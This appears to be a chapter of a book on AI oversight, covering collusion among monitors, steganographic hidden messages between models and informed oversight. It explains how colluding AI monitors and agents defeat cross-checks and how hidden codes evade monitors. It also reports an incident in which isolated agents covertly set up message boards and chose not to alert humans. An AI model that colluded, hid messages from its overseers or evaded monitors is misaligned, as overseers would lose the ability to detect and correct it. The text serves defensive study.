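Prover-estimator debate does not solve the problem of a private fact. It assumes that both players start with the same information about the question and that a person can judge the last claim. In the answer-file example, the argument soon comes down to whether the agent edited the file before logging began. After a clean log, Bob cannot improve on 8.3% by reasoning longer, while the agent knows the answer. The judge in the last round cannot find out either, unless somebody kept a copy of the original file.

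## Collusion: when the fact is shared only among allies

Suppose the agent in the answer-file example tells one of the five monitors what it did, and that monitor votes "not altered" to protect the agent. The overseer is no better off than when only the agent knew. This is collusion, in which parties meant to check one another coordinate against the overseer's interest.

### From one liar to several

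Wettstein's example, in which three people's numbers must add up to zero, shows how a check that catches one liar can miss two. Say the numbers are 4, −1 and −3. A single false report would change the total, but if the first and second people agree to report 5 and −2, the total is still zero. The third person knows only that the other two numbers must add up to 3, and since the false pair does too, has no reason to object.

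The earlier condition therefore has to apply to groups. Let C be a coalition, and let t₋C be what everyone outside it has observed. The coalition has exclusive information if

P(θ | t) ≠ P(θ | t₋C) for some t that can occur.

In the example, no single party has exclusive information, but every pair does. A cross-check is reliable against a coalition only if the honest parties outside it could work out the fact by pooling what they know. The cross-check fails this test against the agent and its ally, because the other four monitors have only the late log. A panel of twenty perfect log readers does better on what the log contains, because if any nineteen colluded, the twentieth would still contradict them. But all twenty together have an informational size of 0.89, the same as a single reader.

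An overseer who doesn't know which parties are colluding needs more than this if the reports come without proof. For any two coalitions that might be colluding, the parties outside both must be able to settle the fact. Suppose what those parties saw fits both an altered file and an unaltered one. The first coalition could lie when the file was altered, and the second when it was not, each reporting what it would have seen in the other case. The overseer would then receive the same reports in both cases.

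If every monitor on a panel has a copy of the original answers and up to k monitors may lie, a vote is safe only with at least 2k + 1 monitors. If an honest monitor can produce its copy and nobody can forge one, k + 1 monitors are enough.

| Possible liars | Copies needed if monitors can only vote | Copies needed if monitors can show them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 5 | 11 | 6 |

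Collusion can also be hard to spot in a panel's results. Suppose five monitors read the late log perfectly, but three are allies of the agent and always vote "not altered". The panel used to catch 20 of every 100 alterations and now catches none. Its accuracy falls only from 90.2% to 90%, because the 18 false accusations per 1,000 runs have disappeared too.

### What two separated witnesses can prove

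Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems need, has an exact result on the value of keeping witnesses apart. In an interactive proof, a prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited time that a statement is true, whether or not it is. The verifier questions the prover and can toss coins that the prover cannot see. The proof system works if some prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true statement, while no prover has more than a tiny chance of convincing it of a false one.

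Adi Shamir proved that a verifier with a single prover can check exactly the problems in PSPACE, which are those solvable with a moderate amount of memory. His proof built on work by Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan.

A simple case shows how a verifier can check so much. Suppose the prover claims that a logical formula with 100 yes-or-no variables is never true. Trying all 2¹⁰⁰ combinations is hopeless. The verifier instead turns the formula into a polynomial that equals 1 for combinations that make the formula true and 0 for the others, so the claim becomes that all these values add up to zero. They then proceed as follows:

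1. The prover works out the sum with the first variable left open, which gives a polynomial g in one variable, and states it.
2. The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the total the prover claimed.
3. The verifier picks a random number r, and the prover must now justify the value g(r) in the same way, with the next variable left open.
4. When no variables remain, the verifier works out the last value itself.

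A prover who lied about the total has to state a false polynomial to pass step 2. Two different polynomials of degree d agree at most at d points, so the false one almost certainly gives a false value at r too, and the prover has to lie again in the next round. The last lie is about a value the verifier can calculate. If no variable appears to a power above 10 and r comes from a set of a million numbers, a liar escapes detection with probability at most 100 × 10 / 1,000,000, or 0.1%.

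Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1991) that a verifier can check everything in NEXP with two provers who cannot communicate. The checkable proof of a true statement in NEXP may be exponentially longer than the statement, perhaps 2¹⁰⁰ lines for a statement of 100 characters. Computer scientists believe NEXP is much larger than PSPACE.

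The second prover keeps the first from adapting its answers to the questions. We can picture the proof as an enormous table of answers, written so that a verifier who looks up a few random entries would almost certainly notice if the statement were false. The verifier can't store the table, and if it asked only one prover for entries, that prover could tailor each answer to the questions already asked. So the verifier asks the first prover all its questions and asks the second prover one of them, chosen at random. The second prover hears only that question, so its possible answers form a fixed table.

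If the statement is false, a fixed table will almost certainly fail the verifier's tests. To pass, the first prover must give at least one answer that differs from the second prover's table. With 100 questions in a round, the verifier has at least a 1% chance of picking a question on which they differ. The probability that the liars survive 1,000 rounds is at most about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or one in 23,000. The harder part of the proof is showing that every problem in NEXP has a table that a verifier can test this way. Babai and colleagues use tables of a polynomial's values, and a test that uses random samples to detect when a table is far from any polynomial of the right kind.

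If the provers could talk freely during a round, they could agree on every answer and would count as one prover, so the verifier's reach would fall back to PSPACE. Planning their strategy in advance or talking between rounds does no harm, because the 1% risk applies to each new round whatever happened before. Within a round, even the timing of a message could carry information, so the verifier may have to fix the order and timing of messages beforehand. Provers who share entangled quantum particles can also correlate their answers without sending any message. Ito and Vidick showed in *A multi-prover interactive proof for NEXP sound against entangled provers* (2012) that a suitable procedure still works against them.

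Cross-examination, which extends debate to NEXP, relies on the same idea.

The analogy fails for the agent and its ally because provers have no private facts. Both provers read the same statement, and mathematics determines whether it is true, so every fixed story supporting a false statement has a flaw the verifier can find. The agent and its ally can tell the story that would have been true if nobody had touched the file. That story has no internal flaw, so a well-prepared pair with a clean log would pass separate questioning. The theorem also assumes the provers are separated, which an overseer has to achieve in practice.

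### Three forms of collusion

Parties can collude openly, in messages the overseer can read. For example, two agents might agree in a shared work log to leave a failed test out of their reports. Detecting this only requires reading the log, though that may be a large task with thousands of agents.

Allies can also communicate through a private channel that the overseer doesn't know about or can't read, such as a file on a shared server or a coded message in ordinary text. Closing the channel stops them from sharing new facts, but they can still carry out a plan they have already made.

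Finally, monitors may collude without exchanging messages because they have the same incentives. In a mild case, they all report "clean" to save themselves work. A more serious case is a panel of monitors that run on the same model as the agent. Each copy could work out what the agent would want hidden, decide to hide it, and expect the other copies to do the same. Separating the copies does not prevent this, because they don't need to communicate.

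Shared incentives can lead a monitor to suppress evidence it has seen, but they don't give it new information. A friendly copy that reads the late log can ignore a trace, and the overseer then misses the 20 alterations per 100 that the log would have revealed. If the log is clean, the copy has no more information than an honest monitor would, and it can learn the decisive fact only through a message from the agent.

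### Agents that were supposed to be isolated

An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 is the most detailed example so far of AI agents communicating when nobody intended them to. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated it in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a report for the evaluation organisation METR. OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on a test of hacking skills, and many of their tasks turned out to be impossible. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but they all installed software through the same internal package repository, where they could see traces of one another's activity. They discovered that they could leave messages there by creating folders with long descriptive names.

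Between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July by switching to a fresh copy of the repository, but agents in the new test started another within about a day of the restart. The investigators also found signs of communication outside the repository.

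About 95% of the agents were instances of one internal model, and their similarity seems to have helped them coordinate. They often understood messages that looked too short to make sense to anyone else. Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because they were the same or similar models doing the same or similar tasks. Two agents also introduced personal mailboxes about five hours apart, apparently without the second having seen the first's, so some of the coordination came from agents independently having the same idea rather than from messages.

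The agents helped one another even when it was against their own interests. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest, and others pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. The investigators did not notice any agents trying to benefit from the group's work without contributing. A search of the transcripts found that between three and six agents considered alerting humans to what the others were doing, but none tried. Some thought that reporting wasn't their task or saw no easy way to do it. Others raised their concerns on the message board, as though the other agents were the proper authority.

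These agents were not monitors, and nobody had asked them to check one another. One researcher told the investigators that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may explain part of their behaviour. The transcripts came only from agents that had used the board, so they cannot show how many others would have ignored it. But the incident is strong evidence that running agents in separate sandboxes does not guarantee that they are isolated from one another if the sandboxes share a service.

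The investigation also had a collusion problem. Its roughly 1,300 transcripts were too long for people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse them. Most of the remaining 5% of the agents ran on this same model. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. The investigators did not catch it lying, but say they could not rule out that it had misled them.

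### Whether collusion among many systems is fragile

Eric Drexler, who argues for building advanced AI as a collection of specialised services, thinks designers can make collusion fail. He made the case in a 2019 report, returned to it in 2022 and reprinted it with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*. He lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder, and claims that ordinary good design already favours the ones that make it harder.

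| Makes collusion easier | Makes it harder | Ordinary reason to design it that way |
|---|---|---|
| Few systems | Many systems | Competing proposals give better answers |
| Collusion works even if some refuse | One refusal ruins it | Any of several critics can expose a bad answer |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | Proposers and critics have different jobs |
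| Free communication | A few controlled channels | Fewer unwanted dependencies |
| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions with little visibility | Fixed models give stable results |
| Everyone knows the situation | Little shared knowledge of it | Each system gets only what its task needs |

The number of systems matters a great deal if one refusal is enough to expose a deception. Suppose each system that knows about the deception has an independent 5% chance of exposing it. With 20 systems, all of them stay silent 36% of the time. With 100, that falls to 0.6%. But if the 100 are copies that always make the same choice, they stay silent 95% of the time, just as one would. As with correlated judges, the overseer then has fewer separate chances than there are systems.

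Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superintelligent AI would probably destroy humanity, respond to this plan in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They compare it to a few children governing a city of sociopaths by playing its factions off against one another. The children might reward informers from a treasure chest, but this would stop working once the sociopaths could take the chest. Monitors are also hard to choose, they argue, because they must be clever enough to understand the other systems' tricks but not so clever that they might betray the overseer.

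Their strongest point is that if misaligned systems help people build a superintelligence that will reliably serve humanity, they may be giving up their last chance of getting what they want. The systems would therefore have the most reason to find a way to cooperate with each other when the overseer most needs them not to.

The two sides are partly describing different systems. Drexler has in mind systems that answer separate questions and whose designers control what each one learns. He argues only that collusion is avoidable. Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind systems with lasting goals and enough power to overturn the arrangement. Rewarding informers could work well against the first kind of system but be useless against the second.

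The OpenAI incident bears on Drexler's claim about ordinary design. The agents were nearly all alike, ran for days and could communicate freely once they had found the board. Drexler says all of these conditions make collusion easier, so the agents' cooperation does not show that varied, well-separated systems would collude. But OpenAI had intended to keep the agents apart, and running many copies of one good model is convenient, so developers may not arrive at the safer design without deliberate effort. Drexler's first two safeguards were arguably present and still didn't help. There were hundreds of agents, and a single early report to a human might have stopped the collusion.

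Even if Drexler is right about collusion, limits on each system's information that make it harder for a conspiracy to spread also leave fewer systems that could reveal one. In the answer-file example, honest critics would still have only the late log, so the overseer would need one of the two allies to talk.

### Rewarding the first to confess

Competition authorities have the same problem with cartels, groups of companies that secretly agree to keep prices high. Usually only the members can prove the agreement exists, so many authorities let the first member that confesses and supplies evidence escape punishment, while the others pay the full fine.

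An invented example shows how this works. Two companies each stand to earn 30 from continuing their cartel, and each faces a fine of 100 if the authority catches them, which happens 20% of the time if neither confesses. Silence is then worth 30 − 20 = 10 to each. Without leniency, confessing would bring a certain fine, so neither would do it. With leniency, a company that confesses alone pays nothing but loses the cartel's profits, and if both confess, each has an even chance of being first. The results for one company are:

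| | Partner stays silent | Partner confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Stay silent | +10 | −100 |
| Confess | 0 | −50 |

Each company does best by doing whatever it expects the other to do. If x is the chance that the partner confesses, confessing is better when −50x > 10 − 110x, that is, when x > 1/6. Leniency therefore gives a company reason to confess even if it has only modest doubts about its partner. Two companies that trust each other completely can still stay silent, unless the authority also pays the first to confess more than 10.

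If an investigation raises the chance of detection from 20% to 28%, silence is worth only 2, and a doubt of about 4% about the partner is enough to make confession the better choice. If the chance of detection is above 30%, confession is better whatever the partner does. This fits the record of the US programme, where an estimated 80 to 90% of applications arrive after the Justice Department has begun to investigate. Leniency seems to work best alongside other ways of finding evidence.

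The effect of leniency programmes is hard to measure because nobody can count hidden cartels. If a programme works, discoveries should rise at first as existing members confess, then fall as fewer cartels form. Miller (2009), in *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement*, compared a model of cartel behaviour with all the US cases brought over a 20-year span and found results consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. In Europe, where the first programme began in 1996, data up to 2003 gave no sign that it had made collusion harder. In laboratory experiments, leniency generally reduces the number of cartels, although in some experiments the cartels that still formed charged higher prices.

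Leniency can work on an AI system only if the system has a way to report, which some of the agents in the OpenAI incident thought they lacked. The system must also believe that the overseer will keep its promise, and it must prefer the reward to whatever collusion offers. That last condition again raises the question of what counts as a reward to a trained model. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that the overseer must remain strong enough to punish systems that stay silent.

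Leniency is less likely to work on copies of one model, because it depends on each party worrying that another will confess first. A copy that expects the others to choose as it does has no such worry, since either all of them will confess or none will. It may also care as much about the group's success as about its own. The agents that accepted failure to help the others behaved as if they did, and the threat of being the only one punished would have little effect on such a system. Leniency is more likely to work on an ally built on a different model, which cannot predict the agent as well and may have less to gain from protecting it.

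Rewards for informing can also produce false confessions. Suppose the overseer offers leniency to the monitor that may be the agent's ally, and the monitor confesses in half the runs where the agent altered the answers but also in 5% of the runs where the agent altered nothing. In 1,000 runs, the overseer gets 50 true confessions and 45 false ones, so a confession raises the chance of an alteration to only 53%, the same as a trace in the late log does. The overseer should therefore reward only evidence that it can check, such as the message in which the agent told its ally what it had done.

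## Hidden messages: when the key is the missing fact

The agent may have hidden its message to the ally inside text that every monitor reads. In the answer-file example, the agent could write an ordinary-looking report on its work for all five monitors and include a hidden account of what it had done that only the ally can recover. This technique is called steganography. The ally recovers the message with a key, which may be a secret number, a private instruction or any other convention it shares with the agent. The four honest monitors lack the key, so they can learn nothing from the report about the alteration.

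If an honest monitor could at least detect that the report carried a hidden message, the overseer would have good reason to investigate. There is an exact mathematical limit on how often a reader without the key can detect one.

### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons described the standard version of the problem in 1984. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads every letter they exchange and will move them to a stricter prison at the first sign of a hidden message. Their letters must therefore look ordinary to the warden.

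Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, made this requirement precise. The warden knows everything about the prisoners' method except the key, and must decide whether a letter is ordinary or carries a hidden message. Let P(m) be the probability of the letter m among ordinary letters and Q(m) its probability among message-carrying ones. The relative entropy between the two distributions is

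D(P‖Q) = Σ P(m) log( P(m) / Q(m) ), summed over all possible letters m.

D(P‖Q) is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Cachin defines a method as ε-secure if D(P‖Q) is at most ε, and perfectly secure if it is zero.

The definition depends on what counts as ordinary, which is a weakness. Random characters can hide a message perfectly if the prisoners' normal letters are also random characters, but Cachin remarks that no warden would allow such letters.

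In 2002, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn proposed a less demanding definition, under which the two kinds of letter may differ as long as no reader with realistic computing power can tell them apart. They proved that methods meeting this definition exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as most cryptographers believe. Here too, whether a fact is exclusive depends on how much computing power those who lack it have.

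### A limit on every reader

However clever a reader is, its method comes down to flagging some set A of possible messages. Its false alarm rate is P(A), the probability that an ordinary message falls in the set, and its detection rate is Q(A). Therefore

detection rate − false alarm rate = Q(A) − P(A) ≤ TV(P, Q) ≤ √( D(P‖Q) / 2 ).

TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one set, so the first inequality holds by definition. The second is Pinsker's inequality, a standard result. A reader that sometimes decides at random is an average of readers with fixed sets, so the same limit applies.

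*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) applies the bound to AI agents that belong to different companies. In its example, the relative entropy is 0.005 nats, so the detection rate can exceed the false alarm rate by at most √0.0025, or 5 percentage points. A monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary reports would then catch at most 6% of reports that contain a hidden message.

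A monitor can nearly reach this bound. If a harmless feature appears in 50% of ordinary reports and 55% of message-carrying ones, and the reports are otherwise alike, the relative entropy is almost exactly 0.005 nats. A monitor that flags every report with the feature then has a detection rate 5 percentage points above its false alarm rate.

The limit is stricter for an overseer who accepts no false accusations. Cachin shows that such an overseer must miss at least a fraction e^(−ε) of the hidden messages, which is 99.5% in this example.

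### More readers and more messages

Having twenty monitors read the same report does not change the bound. Their outputs, and any vote on those outputs, depend only on the report's text, and processing that text cannot increase the relative entropy, just as processing a shared log cannot add information about the answer file.

More messages do help if they are independent and the sender hides something in all of them or in none. Their relative entropies then add up, so n messages raise the limit to √(nε/2). The table compares this limit with the best a reader could do in the harmless-feature example, which is to count the reports that contain the feature.

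| Independent messages | Limit on detection minus false alarms | Best possible in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 points | 5 points |
| 16 | 20 points | 16 points |
| 100 | 50 points | 38 points |
| 400 | None | 68 points |

A monitor that sees only some of the messages loses part of this advantage. Ghanem calculates that a monitor that sees a quarter of them has half the margin. Ghanem also argues that hiding more in each message generally makes the text more unusual, so readers are more likely to detect colluders who communicate a great deal than patient ones who hide only a little in each message. The agent in the answer-file example is harder to detect because it needs only a single yes or no to tell its ally whether the file needs protecting.

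If the relative entropy is zero, neither more readers nor more messages help, because any number of zeros adds up to zero. This is a practical concern because perfectly secure steganographic methods for language models already exist, as Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*.

### What watching cannot settle

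An overseer might also watch what the receiver does after reading each message. Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues (2026) prove in *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* that this adds nothing under certain conditions. In their model, a sender reads a private record and writes a message, and a receiver acts on that message. The monitor is given the exact distribution of the messages, the behaviour of an honest sender and the receiver's response to every possible message. It lacks only a trusted record of which private facts lay behind each message.

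The receiver treats identical messages alike, so if a leaking sender and an honest one produce the same distribution of messages, the receiver's actions also have the same distribution. These distributions don't show how the messages are related to the private facts. For example, if half the private facts are "yes" and half the messages are of a certain kind, those proportions are the same whether that kind of message is unrelated to the facts or is sent exactly when the fact is "yes".

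Pandey and colleagues construct two senders that route each incident report to one of 16 destinations. The destinations, messages and receiver's actions have the same joint distribution for both senders, but one sender reveals nothing about a private yes-or-no fact and the other reveals it every time. In general, a monitor who knows how messages vary with the task can determine the total leak only if, for each version of the task, either the sender has nothing else to reveal or the honest message can take only one form.

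An auditor who knew the private fact behind a message could tell the two senders apart 75% of the time from that message alone. But in the answer-file example, the overseer lacks that fact. If the sender and receiver also share a fresh key for every message, even an auditor who knows the private fact may be unable to detect the leak.

Pandey and colleagues used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and two kinds of leaking sender in their experiments. The first changed the distribution of messages slightly. It gave away a private yes-or-no fact in all 8,192 test messages, yet 98.6% of its reports were correctly directed, compared with 98.9% for an honest sender. The researchers scored each monitor by how often it would rank a random leaking message as more suspicious than a random honest one, where guessing scores 0.5.

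| Monitor | First sender | Sender that nearly preserves the distribution |
|---|---|---|
| General checks of format, wording and predictability | 0.49–0.50 | 0.49–0.50 |
| Knows the first sender's method, one message | 0.645 | 0.504 |
| Knows the first sender's method, 16 messages | 0.972 | 0.540 |

As the theory predicts, extra messages helped a lot when the distributions differed and very little when they almost matched. The second sender still revealed the private fact 97.7% of the time.

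An overseer can do more by restricting what the sender may write. Pandey and colleagues converted every message into one of 17 fixed strings, one for each destination and one for a rejected message, before passing it on. The receiver made exactly the same decisions as before. In their test, where 1.4% of reports went to the wrong place, the converted messages could carry at most 0.028 bits about the private fact. A similar bound holds even if the sender and receiver share a key, because the sender can then leak more only by making more mistakes at its task. But the bound does not cover receivers that need free text, as monitors usually do because they have to read code, commands or explanations.

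### Why an experiment can reveal more

All these limits apply to verdicts that depend on the text alone. The ally's behaviour depends on the key as well:

reader's verdict = f(text)

ally's action = g(text, key)

Cachin's bound allows g to respond strongly to a hidden message that f cannot detect. In Pandey and colleagues' model, the monitor gains nothing from watching the receiver because it already knows how the receiver responds to every message and is uncertain only about the sender. A real overseer usually doesn't know how the receiver responds, but can find out by experiment. It could give the same message to a similar model without the key, or change the message and see whether the receiver acts differently. These experiments can work even when the relative entropy is zero, because they supply evidence that the text doesn't contain.

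A receiver that acts on a code reveals that it has the code. The overseer may still need other evidence to prove that the sender used the code deliberately.

### The steganographic gap

The measure that Anwar and colleagues propose compares a receiver that has the key with an equally able outsider that does not. Both attempt some task chosen by the overseer, once with the message and once without it. For each of them, the usable information in the message is

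I = best average score with the message − best average score without it,

and the steganographic gap is

Δ = I(receiver) − I(outsider).

Dividing Δ by I(receiver) gives the normalised gap, the share of the message's value to the receiver that is unavailable to the outsider.

In the answer-file example, the task could be to judge whether the agent altered the answers, without reading the log. Both models would be right 90% of the time by always answering "not altered". If the agent's report lets the ally reach 100% and doesn't help the outsider, the gap is 10 points and the normalised gap is 1. If the outsider can reach 94% from the report's plain wording, the gap falls to 6 points and the normalised gap to 0.6. The overseer can score the answers only in runs where it knows the truth, so it would have to measure the gap in test runs and assume the ally behaves the same way elsewhere.

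This measure is closely related to Cachin's. Anwar and colleagues consider the task of detecting whether a message carries anything hidden, when half the messages do and the receiver always knows which. The normalised gap is then 1 − TV(P, Q), so it is at least 0.95 for a code that gives readers a margin of at most 5 points, and 1 for a perfectly secure code.

In most of the paper's experiments, a model writes reasoning for its own later use, so it is both sender and receiver. In the simplest one, the researchers scrambled part of the reasoning before showing it to the outsider. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 when the text was fully readable to 1 when every word was scrambled. In another, they trained models to use private codewords while keeping track of a coin. The normalised gap was 0.92 against an outsider that knew none of the codewords, 0.29 against one that had learned half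 of them, and about zero when the outsider was the same model.

Giving the outsider more time to think reduced the gap, because it sometimes worked out the codewords. The gap also depended on the task. With one set of partly scrambled texts, it was near zero when the task was to answer the original question, since the numbers were still readable, but large when the task was to say whether the reasoning mentioned being tested.

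Anwar and colleagues also compared their measure with rewriting, a common defence that rewords text to destroy any hidden code. They trained models to hide loan applicants' nationality in summaries, using six codes carried by layout, wording or meaning. Nationality determined the correct loan decision, and without it a model could be right only about 70% of the time. All six codes produced clear gaps, ranging from 27 to 52 points.

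Light rewriting removed only one of the six codes. Heavier rewriting damaged the content of 16% of the summaries and disrupted the four codes in layout and wording, but the receiver was still right at least 95% of the time with the two carried by meaning. Codes that survive rewriting are a problem for a test Anthropic has used, which trains one copy of a model on original reasoning and another on reworded reasoning. If the copies perform equally well, there may have been no hidden content, or the code may have survived the rewording.

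The largest gap in this experiment, 52 points, was inflated because the outsider did worse than it could have. It was right only 48% of the time, apparently because the summaries looked unlike those it had learned from. Its accuracy rose to 65% when it first rewrote each summary in its own style. Underperformance like this will make an innocent message look suspicious.

### What the gap can miss

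Anwar and colleagues prove several limits on their own measure:

- A hidden message may be useless until the receiver learns something else, such as whether it is still under test. If the audit leaves out that fact, the gap can be zero during the audit and positive afterwards.
- For any finite list of audit tasks, some hidden message has a zero gap on all of them and a positive gap on another task. Adding tasks can only reduce the number of messages that escape, but never to none.
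- If the outsider is less able than the receiver, the gap can be positive with nothing hidden. In one of their examples the message is just a noisy hint, which the receiver uses to be right 69% of the time, while the outsider cannot use it and stays at 50%.

A receiver can also hide the gap by deliberately doing badly. Anwar and colleagues think this is harder than on an ordinary test, because a receiver that ignored the message would look odd. To hide the gap, the receiver would have to match the outsider's score, and the overseer can make this harder by keeping the outsider's identity secret or using several outsiders. A receiver that waits until after the test to act on a message would still escape detection.

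### A test in a simulated market

Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, measures something slightly different: whether a partner acts on a message's exact wording in its own work. The overseer therefore needs no audit task and no correct answers. The test runs on logged conversations:

1. Take the prompt that the partner received, including the speaker's message, and record how the partner acts over several replays.
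2. Reword the message without changing its meaning, and measure how much the partner's actions change.
3. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the public history but not the partner's private instructions, memory or notes.
4. Subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

The measure of change is the total variation distance between the listener's actions before and after rewording, minus the amount expected from chance. It is about 0 if rewording makes no difference and 1 if the listener never makes the same choice again.

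In the experiment, three sellers and three buyers traded for ten simulated hours, and sellers could send one another a message each hour. Copies of DeepSeek v4-flash played the traders, but the speaker's messages came from a script. Ten markets ran under each of five conditions, and Denamganaï replayed 40 hours from each condition. Claude Haiku 5.5 served as a conventional monitor. It read either the speaker's messages alone or every seller's messages, then decided whether the market contained collusion.

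| Condition | Partner's change minus outsider's (95% interval) | Flagged from the speaker's messages | Flagged from all messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus, openly stated intention | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Shared bonus and secret code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 0 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
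| Secret code and stated intention | 0.48 when they agreed, 0.53 when they conflicted | 0 of 10 | 9 of 10 |

The partner-outsider test separated the markets with a code from those without one, but neither version of the monitor did. The monitor flagged no markets when it read only the speaker's messages. When it read everything, it flagged nine of the ten markets without planned collusion, because the sellers talked openly about minimum prices. A competition authority might well have objected to that talk too, so these flags may not all be mistakes. But the monitor never identified the pair with the private agreement, and it flagged the fewest markets when the pair had only a code.

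When the speaker stated its intention openly, the outsider's prices responded slightly to what the message meant, so the near-zero results without a code do not simply mean that the outsider ignored the messages.

This was an easy case. Denamganaï told the partner what the code was, chose a code that rewording would destroy, and tested only one model in one kind of market. The instruction was in the partner's prompt, and the partner's notes mentioned the code in all 40 sampled hours, so an overseer could have found it by reading the logs. The test would be more valuable when the partner's prompt or memory contains a convention in a form that nobody recognises.

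### Codes carried by meaning and collusion without messages

The partner-outsider test cannot detect a code carried by a message's meaning, such as which of several true facts the speaker chooses to mention. Rewording preserves the meaning, so neither the partner nor the outsider changes its behaviour and the difference is zero. The steganographic gap can detect such codes, as the loan experiment shows, if the overseer has chosen a suitable task.

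The test also cannot detect collusion that needs no messages. The two sellers with a shared bonus had a reason to keep prices up together, but their messages were neutral, so the partner had nothing in the wording to react to.

A convention built into the model could also escape the test, because the outsider runs on the same model and might follow it too. Anwar and colleagues found a possible sign of this when they trained a copy of GPT-4.1 to write in cipher. The gap was smaller when the outsiders were other versions of GPT-4.1 than when they were versions of GPT-5, perhaps because models from the same family could partly read the cipher. An outsider from a different company would be less likely to share a convention, but it might behave differently for reasons unrelated to collusion. Denamganaï also assumes that the colluders do not expect the test, and warns that agents could learn to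 check whether a message is authentic before acting on it.

In the answer-file example, the results would depend on which runs the overseer replayed. Suppose every report from the agent contains a hidden request to vote "not altered", and the ally obeys it but would otherwise read the log honestly. If the log is clean, the ally votes "not altered" with or without the request, so rewording the report changes nothing. If the log has a trace, the ally votes "not altered" after the original report and "altered" after the reworded one, while an outsider votes "altered" both times. The test gives a result of 1 in the 38 runs per 1,000 that have a trace and 0 in the rest. The average over all runs would be only 0.04, which the overseer could easily mistake for noise, so it should replay the runs with a trace.

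An ally that had agreed in advance to vote "not altered" every time would need no hidden message and would pass the test even in those 38 runs. The overseer could expose it with a simpler comparison, by giving the same logs to an outsider and seeing that the two disagreed whenever there was a trace of alteration. If the log is clean, though, the ally and an honest monitor would vote the same way, and the overseer could not detect the collusion or the alteration from their votes.

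## Gaining access to what the agent alone knows

When the log shows nothing wrong, the overseer must get the decisive fact from a source other than the monitors' votes. Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who proposed debate, calls the general difficulty the informed oversight problem. An overseer who rewards an agent for its actions needs to know everything the agent knows about how good each action is. Otherwise the agent can earn a reward for an action it knows is bad.

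Even an overseer who is cleverer than the agent can have this problem, because some outputs are easy to produce and hard to check. Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives the example of a Sudoku puzzle with many solutions. The overseer wants a partly filled grid that can be completed, so the agent solves the whole puzzle and hands over part of its solution. The overseer can find solutions too, but most won't match the agent's part, so they don't show whether that part can be completed.

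The agent can settle the matter by showing the rest of its grid. It can't always do the equivalent in another of Arbital's examples, where the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. An agent that hid a message could prove it by revealing the key, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean. The answer file is more like the pictures. A guilty agent could often prove its guilt by producing the original answers, but it has the most reason to withhold this evidence, which is the best available. An innocent agent may be unable to show that it left the file alone.

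### Why human judgements may train the wrong habit

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, ask how to train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, even about things people cannot check. In their main example, a system guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the vault's camera will show. To predict well, it may have to work out what is really happening in the vault. The overseer trains a reporter, an added component that reads the system's internal states and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People watch the video and write the answers used for training.

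A reporter could do well in this training either by translating the system's beliefs into answers or by predicting what a person watching the video would answer. The two kinds of reporter agree as long as the video is reliable, but if a thief covers the camera with a photograph of the diamond, only the one that translates the system's beliefs reports that the diamond is gone.

In the answer-file example, training can favour the wrong reporter. If reviewers label the runs by reading the late log, a reporter that always reports the truth about the file matches only 90.2% of the labels, while one that predicts the reviewers' reading of the log matches all of them. If the reviewers drop every run in which the log is misleading, the two reporters match the labels equally well, so training doesn't favour the truthful one.

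Better labels help up to a point. If the company had secretly kept the original answers for those runs, the truthful reporter would match every label and the other would match only 90.2%. But training could then produce a reporter that predicts what a person with the original answers would conclude. That reporter might still be wrong about anything the file doesn't show, such as whether the agent knew it was cheating. Christiano and his co-authors present the problem as unsolved.

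### A record outside the agent's reach

An overseer can avoid the question of what the agent believes by recording what it does. Suppose a backup service on another machine copies the answer file from time to time. It catches 70% of alterations and misses those made before its first copy. It also raises a false alarm in 1% of honest runs, perhaps because a colleague updated the file. In 1,000 runs, it flags 70 of the 100 alterations and 9 of the 900 honest runs, so

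P(altered | alarm) = 70 / 79 ≈ 89%

P(altered | no alarm) = 30 / 921 ≈ 3.3%.

Verdicts based on the backup alone are right in 70 + 891 runs, or 96.1% of the time.

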